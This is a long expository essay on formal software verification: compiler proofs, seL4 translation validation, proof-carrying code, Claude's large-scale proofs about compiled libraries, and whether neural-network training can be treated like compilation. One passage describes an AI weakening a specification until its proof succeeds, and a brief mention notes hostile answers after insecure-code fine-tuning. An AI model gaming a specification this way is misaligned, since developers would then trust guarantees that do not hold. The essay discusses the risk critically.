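A validator can reject a correct translation because it fails to find a proof, which is inconvenient but safe. It accepts an incorrect translation only if it is faulty, so users need to trust the validator but not the compiler. CompCert also uses a validator to check how it assigns variables to registers.

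George Necula showed in 2000 that the method could handle an existing optimising compiler. His tool compared GCC's internal version of a program before and after each pass, using heuristics to work out what the pass had changed. It validated many of the optimisations GCC performed while compiling itself and the Linux kernel. Necula estimated that building such a tool took about as much effort as writing one compiler pass.

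Checking each compiled program takes less work at the start than proving a theorem about the compiler, such as CompCert's, but more work later, because a validator has to examine every new program. The results stay valid even if nobody understands how the compiler produced the code.

### The seL4 kernel

The most thorough early use of translation validation was on seL4, a small operating-system kernel. An earlier proof of over 200,000 lines had shown that the kernel's C source code met a detailed specification, but it assumed that GCC compiled the C correctly. *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel* (Sewell, Myreen and Klein, 2013) extended the proof to the machine code.

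The seL4 researchers first tried CompCert, but found the result unsatisfactory. CompCert and the seL4 proof used separate formal definitions of C, written in proof assistants with incompatible logics. The definitions might differ, especially where kernel programmers deliberately break the C standard to control the hardware. If they did, both proofs could be correct without together showing that the compiled kernel was correct.

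One of the paper's small examples shows how the method works. A C function takes two unsigned integers, i and j, and returns (i + j) / 2. GCC translated it into three instructions for an ARM processor: add the two registers, shift the result right by one binary place, and return. From these instructions and a formal model of the processor, a tool called a decompiler derived a mathematical function:

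avg(r0, r1) = (r1 + r0) >>> 1

It also produced a proof that the instructions compute this function. Other tools turned the C code into a similar form. Finally, SMT solvers, which are programs that search for values that make a formula true, checked for inputs on which the two versions give different results. If a solver established that there were none, the versions were equivalent.

Both versions use 32-bit arithmetic. If i and j are both 2³¹, their sum is 2³², which doesn't fit, so it wraps round to 0 and both versions return 0. The average is wrong even though the translation is correct, so only the proof that compares the C code with a specification could reveal the mistake.

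Loops need more than this, because a solver cannot examine an unlimited number of passes. The tool looked for one point in the C loop and one in the compiled loop at which the variables matched on every visit, then proved the match by induction. Optimisations that rearrange loops can eliminate any such pair of points, which is one reason the results depended on GCC's optimisation level:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 |
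|---|---|---|
| Machine instructions | 11,736 | 12,299 |
| Pairs of functions to compare | 260 | 225 |
| Proved equivalent | 234 | 145 |
| Proof failed | 0 | 18 |
| Comparison abandoned | 26 | 62 |
| Time for these proofs | 59 minutes | 4 hours 23 minutes |

At level 1, the proofs covered every function in the earlier verification. Of the 26 exceptions, 21 were functions that operate the hardware, which the earlier proof had also left out. Three others contained nested loops, and two included hardware operations in their own code. Level 2 was the kernel's standard setting, and level 1 made the kernel 15–20% slower, so in 2013 users had to choose between the full proof and the faster kernel.

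The proof also left out the kernel's hand-written assembly code and the step that loads the compiled file into memory. Sewell and colleagues made small changes to the C source, such as removing unused gaps in data structures, because their tools could not handle cases where the compiler could choose the layout. They found no errors in GCC, but they did find mismatches between GCC and the earlier proof's definition of C, none of them serious. For example, GCC assumes that a program never uses one memory address for two incompatible types of data, an assumption the earlier proof had not specifically addressed.

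Both proofs used the same formal version of the C code, so the combined result no longer depended on whether that version followed the C standard. The trusted base now contained the ARM processor model, the comparison tools and the SMT solvers instead of GCC. One conversion between formats had no proof. The follow-up paper *Formal Replay of Translation Validation for Highly Optimised C* (2014) aimed to repeat the result with more dependable tools. The group's page *Proving compilation correctness* describes a later version of the tools for 64-bit RISC-V, an openly published processor design.

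### Letting the producer write the proof

The seL4 researchers both constructed the proof and checked it. Necula and Peter Lee had separated these jobs in 1996 with a method they called proof-carrying code. Their example was a packet filter, a small program that decides which incoming network packets an application receives. A filter runs fastest inside the operating-system kernel, but a faulty or malicious one could overwrite anything there.

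The kernel's developers publish a safety policy under which a filter may read only the packet and a small working area, may write only to the working area, and must finish. When a filter arrives, the kernel uses the filter's machine code to compute a formula that is true only if the code follows the policy. The filter's author must supply a proof of that formula, and the kernel checks each step.

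Suppose a packet has n bytes and the filter takes a number k from the packet, then reads the byte at position k. The formula requires that 0 ≤ k < n whenever the read happens. If the code first tests whether k is in this range and stops if it isn't, the author can use that test in the proof. If the code has no test, some packet makes the formula false, so the author cannot construct a valid proof.

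Checking a proof is routine, even though finding one may take ingenuity. In Necula and Lee's experiments the check took 1 to 3 milliseconds, and the filter then ran without further safety checks. The check doesn't depend on who wrote the filter. If someone alters the filter before it reaches the kernel, the kernel computes the formula from the altered code, so either the proof fails or the altered filter is also safe. A filter that passes could still be useless. For example, one that rejects every packet satisfies the policy, because the policy doesn't cover which packets the application wants.

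A language model can also be the untrusted producer. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that writing proofs suits language models particularly well, because a small checker rejects any invalid proof and the model can try again. A model that is usually wrong wastes computation but does not get a false theorem accepted, as long as the checker is correct and the theorem is fixed in advance.

### Claude's proofs about compiled libraries

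In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a formal-methods company, applied this division of work on a large scale. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code in 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by running it on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs, a method called fuzzing.

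Fuzzing requires small test programs that pass an input to a library's functions. Claude turned these programs into formal specifications and proved them for 239 entry points, where the tests start. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), each proof shows that for any input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check that the programmers wrote into the code). No fuzzer could try all of these inputs, because there are more than 10²⁴⁰ that are only 100 bytes long.

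The proof assistant Rocq checked the proofs, which concern machine code for RISC-V processors. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, reports 180 million lines, while Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, reports a billion. Even the lower figure is more than 4,000 times the length of the 2009 CompCert development. Length is a poor measure of difficulty, but no team of people could have written that much by hand.

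If a program can crash, there is no valid proof that it can't, and a failed attempt can lead to the fault. The Ukrainian news site РБК-Украина, in *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, reports that Claude found hundreds of hidden bugs, some of which ordinary tests had missed for years. They included:

- a counter that could fall below zero during decompression and cause a write outside the permitted memory;
- an error in an image decoder that appeared only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory;
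- an out-of-range read that depended on the order of operations on open files;
- a vulnerability in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files;
- a logic error that let a program get around a restriction on loading files.

Claude also repaired bugs and wrote new proofs for the corrected programs. The image-decoder error shows what proofs add, since fuzzers usually test much smaller inputs than those that trigger it. Those inputs are close to 64 MB, the largest size the proofs cover.

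РБК-Украина also reports Anthropic's warning that verified software can still have bugs. Each guarantee applies only to the property, inputs and assumptions in its proof. The work covers single-threaded, statically linked programs running in a model of Linux on RISC-V. The theorem doesn't cover functions that the test program never calls.

The proof is about the RISC-V machine code, whereas most personal computers and servers use x86 or ARM processors and therefore run different compiled versions of these libraries. Fixing a bug in the source code helps users of every version, but extending the proof to an x86 version would require either a new proof or a way to show that the x86 and RISC-V versions behave alike.

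Work has begun on x86, whose instruction set is harder to model than RISC-V. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) presents a computer-checked proof about the whole behaviour of a Linux process running a 64-bit x86 program, including its standard C library. Leip argues that proofs about machine code need a much smaller trusted base than proofs about source code, because they depend on neither the compiler nor a definition of the programming language.

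A bug found in software written in Lean, a proof assistant and programming language, supports this argument. The blogger kirancodes fuzzed a verified version of the compression library zlib and found a buffer overflow, a write past the end of a memory area. The fault was in Lean's runtime, the unverified software that Lean programs need in order to run. A proof about the entire compiled program would have had to cover the runtime, so it could not have succeeded while the overflow was reachable.

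### What the proofs have to state

Not crashing is a convenient property because almost every program should have it, so the same definition works for 123 libraries. But most of what people want from software is specific to the program. In *Cyber Defence*, a New York Times article on companies that use AI to verify software, Metz notes that someone first has to write down how an application should behave.

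It is easy to write a specification that leaves out a requirement. Suppose a developer wants a program that sorts a list, and specifies only that each number in the output must be at least as large as the one before it. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification. The developer must also require that the output contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. A proof checker cannot detect that this second requirement is missing, because the proof of the first is valid.

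This problem becomes worse when the producer of the program also writes the specification. If an AI system cannot prove that its program is correct, it can weaken the specification until a proof succeeds. Inc. Russia reports that June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who lead the verification company Proofcraft, warned that AI-written specifications can give developers a false sense of security. Klein worked on the seL4 proofs. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for another verification company, argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult part is choosing the specification and the model of the program. They discuss a case where Claude translated software into a formal language and found real bugs, but note that a proof about such a translation does not yet show that the original code is correct.

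Nobody has to trust the producer's skill or honesty, but someone other than the producer has to decide what the proof must state, or at least read the statement and agree that it is right. For the login program, the source code can serve as that statement, because it describes which passwords the compiled program should accept. For a packet filter, the statement is the kernel's safety policy. The same kind of check can be applied to trained weights, regardless of who trained them or how, but only for properties that can be written as a formula, such as robustness.

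## Whether training can be treated as compilation

If training were a kind of compilation that produced weights instead of machine code, a theorem like CompCert's might show that properties of what the developers wrote also hold for the weights.

### Data as source code

The best-known comparison of training to compilation is Andrej Karpathy's 2017 essay "Software 2.0". As *Wasted large language models* (2026) explains, he called ordinary code Software 1.0 and neural networks, whose weights hold the computer's instructions, Software 2.0. In his account, the data set and the architecture are the source code, and training compiles them into a binary. *Agility in Software 2.0* (2021) gives a practical reason for working this way. For many tasks, people can collect and label good data more easily than they can program the mapping from inputs to outputs.

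In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah makes the same comparison, starting from the trained network rather than the training process. He likens the weights to a program's binary, the architecture to the virtual machine that runs it, and the values passing between layers to the program's memory. In this analogy, researchers who try to understand a network are reverse engineers working without the source code.

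Training resembles compilation in several ways. In both, an automatic procedure turns what people write into something that a computer runs and people find hard to read. To change the result, developers usually edit what they wrote and repeat the procedure. If the seed and the order of arithmetic are fixed, training produces the same file every time, as compilers normally do.

A programmer can apply a proof about source code to machine code because of semantic preservation, the guarantee that the compiled program behaves only in ways the source allows. *Can chatbots craft correct code?*, by the security company Trail of Bits, describes a compiler's contract as determinism plus semantic preservation, but the proof requires only the latter. A compiler that picks registers at random can preserve the program's meaning every time, even though its machine code varies. A compiler that always translates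 + as − is deterministic but changes what the program does.

### What the data leave open

Semantic preservation relates the meaning of the source to the meaning of the output, so the source needs a meaning of its own. The definition of C specifies what a valid program does on each input before anyone compiles it. A data set lists correct answers for only some inputs, and the loss measures errors only on those. Neither specifies a correct answer for any other input, so training has no meaning to preserve there.

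One reply is that C also leaves some behaviour undefined. Trail of Bits asked three leading language models to translate a C function that returns n + 1 into Python, and all three wrote the obvious Python version. If n is the largest number a C integer can hold, the C function's behaviour is undefined, but the Python function returns n + 1. Trail of Bits counts this as a change of meaning, but the translation is correct by Leroy's definition of semantic preservation, which allows the compiled program to do anything when the source program's behaviour is undefined.

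A data set could likewise be treated as a program with defined behaviour on the examples and undefined behaviour everywhere else. Any weights that fit the examples would then be a correct compilation. The theorem would be true but almost useless, because it wouldn't cover the new inputs that the model is trained to handle. A C programmer can avoid undefined behaviour by checking n before adding 1, but developers can't restrict a model to its training examples without defeating the purpose of training it.

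Another reply is to count more things as source: the architecture, the learning rate, the seed and so on. Together these do determine an output for every input. The trouble is that the only definition of that output is "whatever the trained network computes", so the requirement that the weights behave as the source prescribes becomes the requirement that they behave as they do. Even a training program full of bugs would pass. (Correct implementation is a different requirement, and a meaningful one, because it compares the code with an algorithm that someone described separately.)

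*Spec2Weights* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) proves a simple version of the underlying point. If two functions agree on every input in the training range and differ beyond it, a learner that sees only examples from that range gets the same examples for both. It therefore returns the same model or, if it makes random choices, the same distribution of models. For example, two tax schedules might agree on incomes up to $600,000, above which one charges an extra 10 cents per dollar. At $1 million they differ by $40,000, so a deterministic learner trained on incomes up to $500,000 must be wrong by at least $20,000 at that income for one of the two schedules, however many examples it sees from its training range.

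If developers hold out a random sample of the examples from training, the model's accuracy on that sample is a good estimate of its average accuracy on future inputs from the same source. It is weak evidence of how the model will perform on any particular input, or on inputs from a different source.

### Two weights and two examples

A very small model shows what can still be proved. Its output is w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂, and its training data are two examples: the input (1, 1) with correct answer 1, and (2, 2) with correct answer 2. If s = w₁ + w₂, the model's answers are s and 2s, so it gets both examples right exactly when s = 1.

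The loss is the squared error averaged over the two examples, which is 2.5·(s − 1)², and its gradient is 5(s − 1) for each weight. A step of gradient descent with learning rate η subtracts the same amount, 5η(s − 1), from both weights, so the difference d = w₁ − w₂ never changes. If η is 0.05, each step halves the distance between s and 1.

Starting from (0, 0), the weights go to (0.25, 0.25), then (0.375, 0.375), and approach (0.5, 0.5). Starting from (3, 0), they go to (2.5, −0.5), then (2.25, −0.75), and approach (2, −1). Both limits fit the data perfectly, but on the input (0, 1) the first gives 0.5 and the second gives −1.

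Suppose the output is a price, which should never be negative when the inputs aren't. This requirement holds exactly when neither final weight, (1 + d)/2 or (1 − d)/2, is negative, which means |d| ≤ 1. If the initial weights are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, their difference d has a standard deviation of about 0.71, and the requirement holds for about 84% of seeds.

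| Property of the final weights | Runs in which it holds | What the proof uses |
|---|---|---|
| The output on (c, c) is c, for every c | All | The data, the architecture and the update rule |
| The output on (0, 1) is −1 | Those with d = 3, such as the run from (3, 0) | Also the initial weights of that run |
| No non-negative input gives a negative output | About 84% | Also the distribution of initial weights |

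The property in the top row holds for (100, 100), which is far from both examples. So even without a compiler-style theorem, we can sometimes prove properties of what training produces, even on new inputs. The proof here depends on the architecture, which can only compute weighted sums.

The 84% depends on the standard deviation of the initial weights, which is chosen independently of the data. With a standard deviation of 2, the figure drops to 28%, and with 0.1, the chance of failure is less than one in 100 billion. A developer who tested the model only on inputs of the form (c, c) would see perfect scores in every case. Adding one more training example, such as (1, 0) with answer 0.5, would determine both weights and remove the dependence on the seed.

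### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, gave this problem its usual name in machine learning. They call a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training source. This becomes a practical problem when those models behave differently in other settings. They distinguish underspecification from cases where relying on the wrong feature improves performance on the training data. For example, some skin lesion classifiers came to rely on the ink marks that surgeons draw around suspicious spots. One would expect every run on such data to show the same fault, whereas underspecification leads to faults that appear in some runs but not others.

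One example from D'Amour and colleagues is an epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the number of days D for which people stay infectious. Early case counts determine only the growth rate, β − 1/D. A growth rate of 0.1 per day fits both β = 0.3 with D = 5 and β = 0.15 with D = 20, but about 6% of people are infected at the peak of the first epidemic and about 30% at the peak of the second. D'Amour and colleagues show fits to the same early data whose predicted peaks differ by orders of magnitude.

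They then looked for the same effect in large networks. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the seed. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger classifier, from one set of weights pretrained on far more images. The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, and the standard deviation between copies.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
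| Standard test set | 75.9 ± 0.1 | 86.2 ± 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7 ± 2.4 | 55.5 ± 0.8 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 ± 0.8 | 46.2 ± 1.9 |
| ObjectNet (familiar objects in varied settings) | 25.9 ± 0.2 | 52.0 ± 0.5 |

Accuracy on the standard test set poorly predicted which copies would do well on damaged images. The larger model did better on every test, but while its copies varied less than the smaller model's on pixelated images, they varied more on images with altered contrast. The copies differed much less on ObjectNet, so changing the test images does not always reveal large variation.

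For their language experiments, D'Amour and colleagues took five pretrained copies of BERT, a model with 340 million weights, and fine-tuned each one 20 times. All 100 resulting models scored between 96.0% and 96.5% at working out whom a pronoun refers to, but they differed in how far they relied on stereotypes about professions. The correlation between a model's gender associations and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, and had almost no relation to accuracy.

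The two-weight model has too few independent examples to determine its weights. Language models often train on many more tokens than they have weights (OPEN-1B had about 250 tokens per weight), but these counts don't settle whether the data determine the weights. Researchers have to measure how much the seed matters, and since 2020 they have found that greater size often reduces its effect.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, examined five small Pythia language models, each trained with ten different random seeds. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. Some copies of the smaller models never learned it. All ten copies learned it at both 160 million and 410 million weights, but at different points in training. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*,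 replaced the last attention layer and the output layer of a Qwen model with random weights 80 times, and trained each version further on text that included multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10% of the mix, the versions with half a billion weights split into two groups. One scored near 0% because it had not learned the answer format, and the other scored at least 25%, which is the score expected from guessing. All the versions with 1.5 billion weights learned the format.

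Models trained with different seeds can also agree more on some predictions than on others. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared next-token probabilities across such models. Larger models grew more alike again late in training, but smaller ones never did. Predictions of common words and grammatical words agreed more reliably than predictions of rare words and content words.

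The seed can still matter a great deal outside the training domain. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned a speech-recognition model with six seeds on 460 hours of audiobook recordings. The six error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on held-out recordings from the same collection, but by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, a different collection. The seed with the lowest error rate on the audiobooks had the highest on Common Voice. All six runs began from identical weights, so the seed mainly affected data order and dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. Without dropout, 78% of the variation in their main fairness measure remained.

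Ginjala and colleagues also found that the seed's effect grew between 100 and 460 hours of speech, then shrank but didn't disappear with 960 hours of more varied speech. More data therefore doesn't reliably reduce the effect, at least at this scale. The seed can even determine whether a safety problem appears. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), fine-tuning on insecure code produced hostile answers consistently across seeds in only 2 of the 12 open models.

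Most of these models are small, because training a large one dozens of times costs too much. The results roughly fit a pattern in which bigger models more reliably learn the behaviour that training rewards. They give much less reason to expect separately trained models to agree on behaviour that the training data barely test.

### If the run is deterministic

Someone might object that once a particular run's inputs are fixed, Train(code, data, seed, order) has exactly one value. Every fact about how the resulting weights behave, including on inputs nobody has tried, would then follow from things the developers chose or recorded.

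This is true, and the two-weight model shows that such a derivation can be useful. Since d never changes and s approaches 1, the run from (3, 0) must end at (2, −1), and we can work this out without computing any steps. The same argument about training applies to every other starting point.

Nobody has a comparable shortcut for large networks. Velez-Ginorio, Amin and colleagues (2025) note in *Compiling to linear neurons* that no one knows how to predict exactly how a nonlinear network will learn. Small disturbances make prediction harder. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports results for sets of five language models with 300 million weights each. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, 0.0072 when only the order of the data varied and 0.0082 when both did. If the two sources had acted independently, the last figure would have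 been about 0.0105. Five models give only a rough estimate, but the result fits earlier evidence that almost any small disturbance early in training is enough to produce most of the variation between runs.

Deriving the exact weights would require following every update, including its rounding. For OPEN-1B, that means roughly 85,000 updates to 1.61 billion numbers, which amounts to doing the training run. This would produce the file W*, but one would still have to prove that W* has property P. That proof would be the same if W* had come from an unknown source.

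A verified compiler lets a programmer reason about a few pages of C instead of the machine code. Deterministic training does not by itself give a model's developers a shorter text to reason about in place of the weights.

### Rice's theorem

A more sweeping objection is that nobody can prove anything interesting about trained weights. It appeals to Henry Gordon Rice's 1953 theorem, which states that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a given property, if the property concerns what programs compute and some programs have it while others don't.

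The proof uses the halting problem, which Turing had shown that no algorithm can solve: deciding whether an arbitrary program ever finishes. Suppose a program that runs forever lacks the property, and let G be a program that has it. For any program A, build a program B that first runs A and then does what G does. If A finishes, B behaves like G and has the property. If A runs forever, so does B, and B lacks it. An algorithm that could always decide whether B has the property would therefore solve the halting problem. (If programs that run forever do have the property, the same argument works for its opposite.)

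Rice's theorem concerns a single algorithm that must answer correctly for all programs. It does not prevent a proof about one chosen program, such as Hoare's proof about division, so it does not support the objection that nothing can be proved about trained weights because they are an arbitrary program. Sewell and colleagues proved that the seL4 kernel's machine code matched its C source, even though no algorithm can decide whether two arbitrary programs are equivalent. Their tools did not have to reach an answer for every function, and the theorem does not apply to a checker that may answer "don't know".

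The models a training method might produce are not arbitrary programs, and one proof can sometimes cover all of them. In the two-weight example, a short proof shows that every run ends with w₁ + w₂ = 1. Proofs can therefore still help if, as a defender of the objection could say, developers need assurance about every model their method might produce and not just about single programs. Developers can also check only the models they intend to release.

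Most neural networks are also much simpler than the arbitrary programs that Rice's theorem covers. A typical image classifier takes inputs of a fixed size and performs a fixed number of operations, so it always finishes. It has finitely many possible inputs, so in principle someone could try them all. A language model that generates text can run for longer, but limiting the length of its input and output makes the number of cases finite again.

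The obstacle is the amount of computation that verification takes. A 28 by 28 pixel greyscale image with 256 shades has about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible versions, too many to check one by one. Cleverer methods avoid listing them, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that verification remains hard in the worst case even for networks whose weights are all −1, 0 or 1. The objection is right that people find software easier to verify if they wrote it with verification in mind, whereas gradient descent does not arrange weights to make proofs easier.

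### Weights compiled from programs

Researchers can compile a program into weights without gradient descent. *Adaptive Neural Compilation* (2016) describes an early compiler that produces a weight matrix whose size grows in proportion to the number of lines in the program. The compiled weights were meant as a good starting point for training, but the researchers had to soften them first because the exact weights gave almost no gradient. Training could then find a different algorithm with a lower loss than the original. If it does, the correctness of the compiled program is no longer evidence about the new weights.

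Velez-Ginorio and colleagues proved the correctness of a compiler that translates Cajal, a small programming language, into linear neurons, which only multiply their inputs by weights and add the results. Cajal's data are true, false, and functions built from them. The compiler represents true as (1, 0) and false as (0, 1).

To compile the function "if x then false else true", the compiler works out the result for each value of x and uses the two results as the columns of a matrix. True is encoded as (1, 0) and false as (0, 1). The function returns false for true and true for false, so the columns are (0, 1) and (1, 0), in that order. Multiplying this matrix by the vector for true gives the vector for false. The theorem is that any complete Cajal program that returns true or false evaluates to a value v exactly when the compiled neurons output the vector for v.

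Two results are enough here because a linear function of two numbers is determined by its values at (1, 0) and (0, 1). The two-weight model was also linear, but its second training input, (2, 2), was a multiple of its first, (1, 1), so the data determined the sum of the weights but not their difference. Cajal's compiler can use whatever inputs it needs, and the source program gives an output for each, whereas a training set has outputs only for the inputs that someone collected.

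Cajal has no data of unlimited size, such as numbers or lists, and functions that take functions as inputs quickly need many neurons. The theorem also stops applying where compiled neurons connect to trained ones. In one experiment, a network had to return an image unchanged if it showed the digit 1, and otherwise produce an image of a 1. Velez-Ginorio and colleagues compiled the "if" and trained the rest, which had 627,200 adjustable weights. The compiled "if" mixes its two branches in proportion to the two numbers it receives, because a hard switch would give training no useful gradient. The trained part might send it a pair such as (1.3, 4.7), which represents neither true nor false.

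The partly compiled network learned the task faster than an ordinary network with the same number of adjustable weights. The ordinary network mostly learned to produce a 1 whatever it was shown. The partly compiled network still made mistakes, such as failing to return an image of a 1 that looked rather like a 2, because the trained recogniser had misclassified it. Knowing what each part was for helped the researchers find and correct this fault, but the theorem could not have ruled it out.

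Bhattacharjee and colleagues used a language model in place of a compiler. Given a description in plain English, Claude wrote a Python program that set every weight of a small network, with no training data or gradient descent. The researchers then tried to prove each network exact on all inputs in a stated range. They succeeded for 12 of 15 networks, which had between 127 and 194,618 weights. Some examples:

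| Task | Weights | Inputs covered | How they checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic and logic on 8-bit numbers | 8,840 | All 327,680 | Tried every input |
| Day of the week | 19,207 | All dates from 1600 to 2399 | Tried every input |
| Card-number checksum | 31,298 | All 10¹⁶ sixteen-digit numbers | Followed 145 possible internal states |
| Whether a king is in check | 194,618 | Boards that meet a few basic rules | An SMT solver |
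| Shortest path | 177 | Graphs of any size with edge lengths 1 to 5, for distances up to 4,096 | Induction |

These proofs apply to the rounded arithmetic that computers use. The usual 32-bit floating-point format can represent every whole number up to 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, exactly. If all the weights and inputs are whole numbers and the absolute values of the terms in each sum add up to no more than that limit, no addition needs rounding, so the order of addition doesn't affect the result. In the checksum network the largest such total was 44,405. The same reasoning works for simple binary fractions.

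The proofs found failures that ordinary tests could miss. The shortest-path network passed every test on graphs with up to 200 points, but its proof predicted that it would fail at distance 4,097, and it did. The researchers also deliberately changed single weights. Of the 567 changes that broke a network, tests on 20,000 random inputs missed 42.

This is closer to translation validation than to a verified compiler, because Claude can make mistakes and the evidence for each network comes from its own proof. In the first version of the day-of-week network, Claude wrote a constant as 4 instead of 5, which made every date wrong by one day. Claude's first attempts were exact for 25 of 30 new descriptions. The other five, all tax schedules, were within 11 cents at every whole-dollar income tested.

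Bhattacharjee and colleagues also trained networks with the same architectures on examples. The networks learned to check completed Sudoku grids perfectly. On the card-number checksum, they did no better than guessing, even after more than 10 million examples. Networks trained on dates from 1900 to 2099 got at most 15.4% of weekdays right in other centuries, compared with 14.3% for guessing. The written weights show that the architectures can represent the correct checksum and weekday rules, but gradient descent on the examples did not produce them.

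The certificates hold only under strict conditions. The shortest-path network can be wrong from the first step if it runs in 16-bit arithmetic, which many AI systems use for speed. None of the networks is a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, and the largest is thousands of times smaller than OPEN-1B. The proof compares the network with whatever rule it was given, so an outdated tax schedule would also pass the check. The tasks all have rules that someone could write down in full, whereas people mostly use training when they can't write the rule. When the rule can be written, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge, an ordinary program is usually simpler.

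## What a proof of correct training code says about the weights

Training code is an ordinary program, unlike the weights it produces, so engineers can try to prove that it does what the method on paper prescribes. This claim is called correct implementation.

### Bugs that leave the loss falling

A serious bug in training code can go unnoticed, because a model with a wrong gradient usually still learns something, whereas in most programs a serious bug causes a failure that someone notices. Suppose a bug in the two-weight model stops w₂ from changing. Starting from (0, 0), the weights go to (0.25, 0), then (0.4375, 0), and approach (1, 0). The loss still falls to zero, and the only visible symptom is slightly slower learning. But on the input (0, 1), the model gives 0 instead of the 0.5 it would give with correct code.

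Large training runs have bugs of this kind. Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Plumbline*, describe a system that Amazon uses to compare each part of a training run with a trusted reference. In September and October 2026 it found 61 problems across three training frameworks and five language models. Of these, 32 were silent, meaning that the loss still fell while the run trained or produced the wrong model. For example:

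- One framework loaded gpt-oss-20b with a matrix transposed in each of its 32 experts (subnetworks that handle different tokens). The matrices were square, so no size check failed. The loss started at 17.08 instead of 1.48, and then fell.
- Some weights in DeepSeek-V4-Flash received eight times their proper gradient, because eight GPUs added up a total that they had already added up.
- The loss for GLM-5.3-Flash skipped the token that ends a reply, so the model was not trained to stop.

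At least 16 of the silent problems occurred in runs that passed the system's own checks for stable training.

In *Training with Confidence*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues studied 88 silent errors with known causes. About a third came from users' code and another third from the frameworks, but 12% came from hardware or its drivers, which no proof about training code would cover. The best-known case occurred during the training of BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion weights that trained on 384 GPUs for three and a half months. Every GPU in a group kept a full copy of some layers because they were small. A bug limited the size of the gradient only for the first GPU's copy, so the copies drifted apart, and nobody noticed for 10 days.

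Jiang and colleagues built a tool, TrainCheck, to catch such errors during a run. It records what happens in well-tested example programs, looks for rules that always hold there, and checks new runs against those rules. For example, one rule is that copies of the same layer on different GPUs stay equal. The tool detected 18 of 20 reproduced errors within one training step of their occurring, and found six new bugs in popular libraries. These results are a good reason to monitor training runs, but the rules are generalisations from examples, so a run that breaks none of them can still be wrong.

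Splitting the work across many GPUs is a large source of bugs in its own right. Lu, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *TrainVerify*, went through the change logs and issue reports of three frameworks and counted the bugs that only parallel training can have. Some bugs fall into more than one category:

| Cause | Megatron-LM | DeepSpeed | nnScaler |
|---|---|---|---|
| An operation split up wrongly | 16 | 18 | 19 |
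| Steps in the wrong order | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Wrong or missing communication | 8 | 13 | 5 |
| Total | 26 | 28 | 25 |

Testing is a weak defence against these bugs. A developer could train the same model on one device and compare the results, but no single device can train the largest models. Even for small models, the two results differ slightly because the numbers are added in a different order, so a small bug can look like rounding error.

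### Certigrad's theorem

The first machine-checked proof about a training system concerned its gradients. In *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics*, Selsam, Liang and Dill (2017) used the proof assistant Lean to write a system called Certigrad and prove its central algorithm correct.

They illustrate the approach with the function log(1 + eˣ). Suppose a programmer enters its derivative as 1/(1 + eˣ) and tries to prove this correct. Lean applies the rules of calculus and leaves one equation to prove:

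1/(1 + eˣ) = eˣ/(1 + eˣ)

This is false for every x except 0, so the proof cannot be finished. The right-hand side is the formula the programmer should have used. A test at x = 0 would have missed the mistake.

Certigrad trains models that make random choices while computing their loss, so the quantity to minimise is the average loss over those choices. Computing that average exactly is usually impossible, and the system instead samples the choices and computes a gradient from the sample. The theorem is

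E[sampled gradient] = ∇ E[loss]

where E stands for the average over the random choices. An estimate with this property is called unbiased. If the true gradient is 2, a procedure that returns 0 half the time and 4 half the time is unbiased, although it never returns 2. A procedure that always returns 1.9 is biased.

The theorem requires that the model's description be well formed, that the derivatives and integrals involved exist, and that the order of differentiation and integration can validly be swapped. Selsam and colleagues wrote a program that proves these conditions for particular models and used it on a small network that learns to compress and regenerate images of handwritten digits. Training that network took 7% longer per pass through the data than in TensorFlow, Google's widely used framework. The proof also exposed two mistakes in a short piece of code they had written to speed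 up the gradient computation.

The theorem applies to the gradient computed at each training step, whatever weights the run has reached. It would rule out the bug that froze w₂, but it doesn't establish what final weights the steps produce. Even with correct gradients, the two-weight model ends up giving negative prices for about 16% of seeds. If a developer writes down the wrong loss, the theorem guarantees only unbiased gradients of that loss. It also doesn't cover what the optimiser does with the gradient.

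### Gradients for current architectures

*TorchLean* extends this kind of proof to a framework whose programs look much like those in PyTorch, the most common training library. It represents a network as a graph of operations, such as matrix multiplications, and computes gradients by backpropagation, which works backwards through the graph from the loss. The central theorem is that for any such graph G, input x and vector v,

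backprop(G, x, v) = (derivative of G at x)ᵀ · v

When G outputs a single loss and v is 1, the right-hand side is the gradient. The theorem assumes that each operation's derivative rule is correct, and the framework has separate proofs of those rules.

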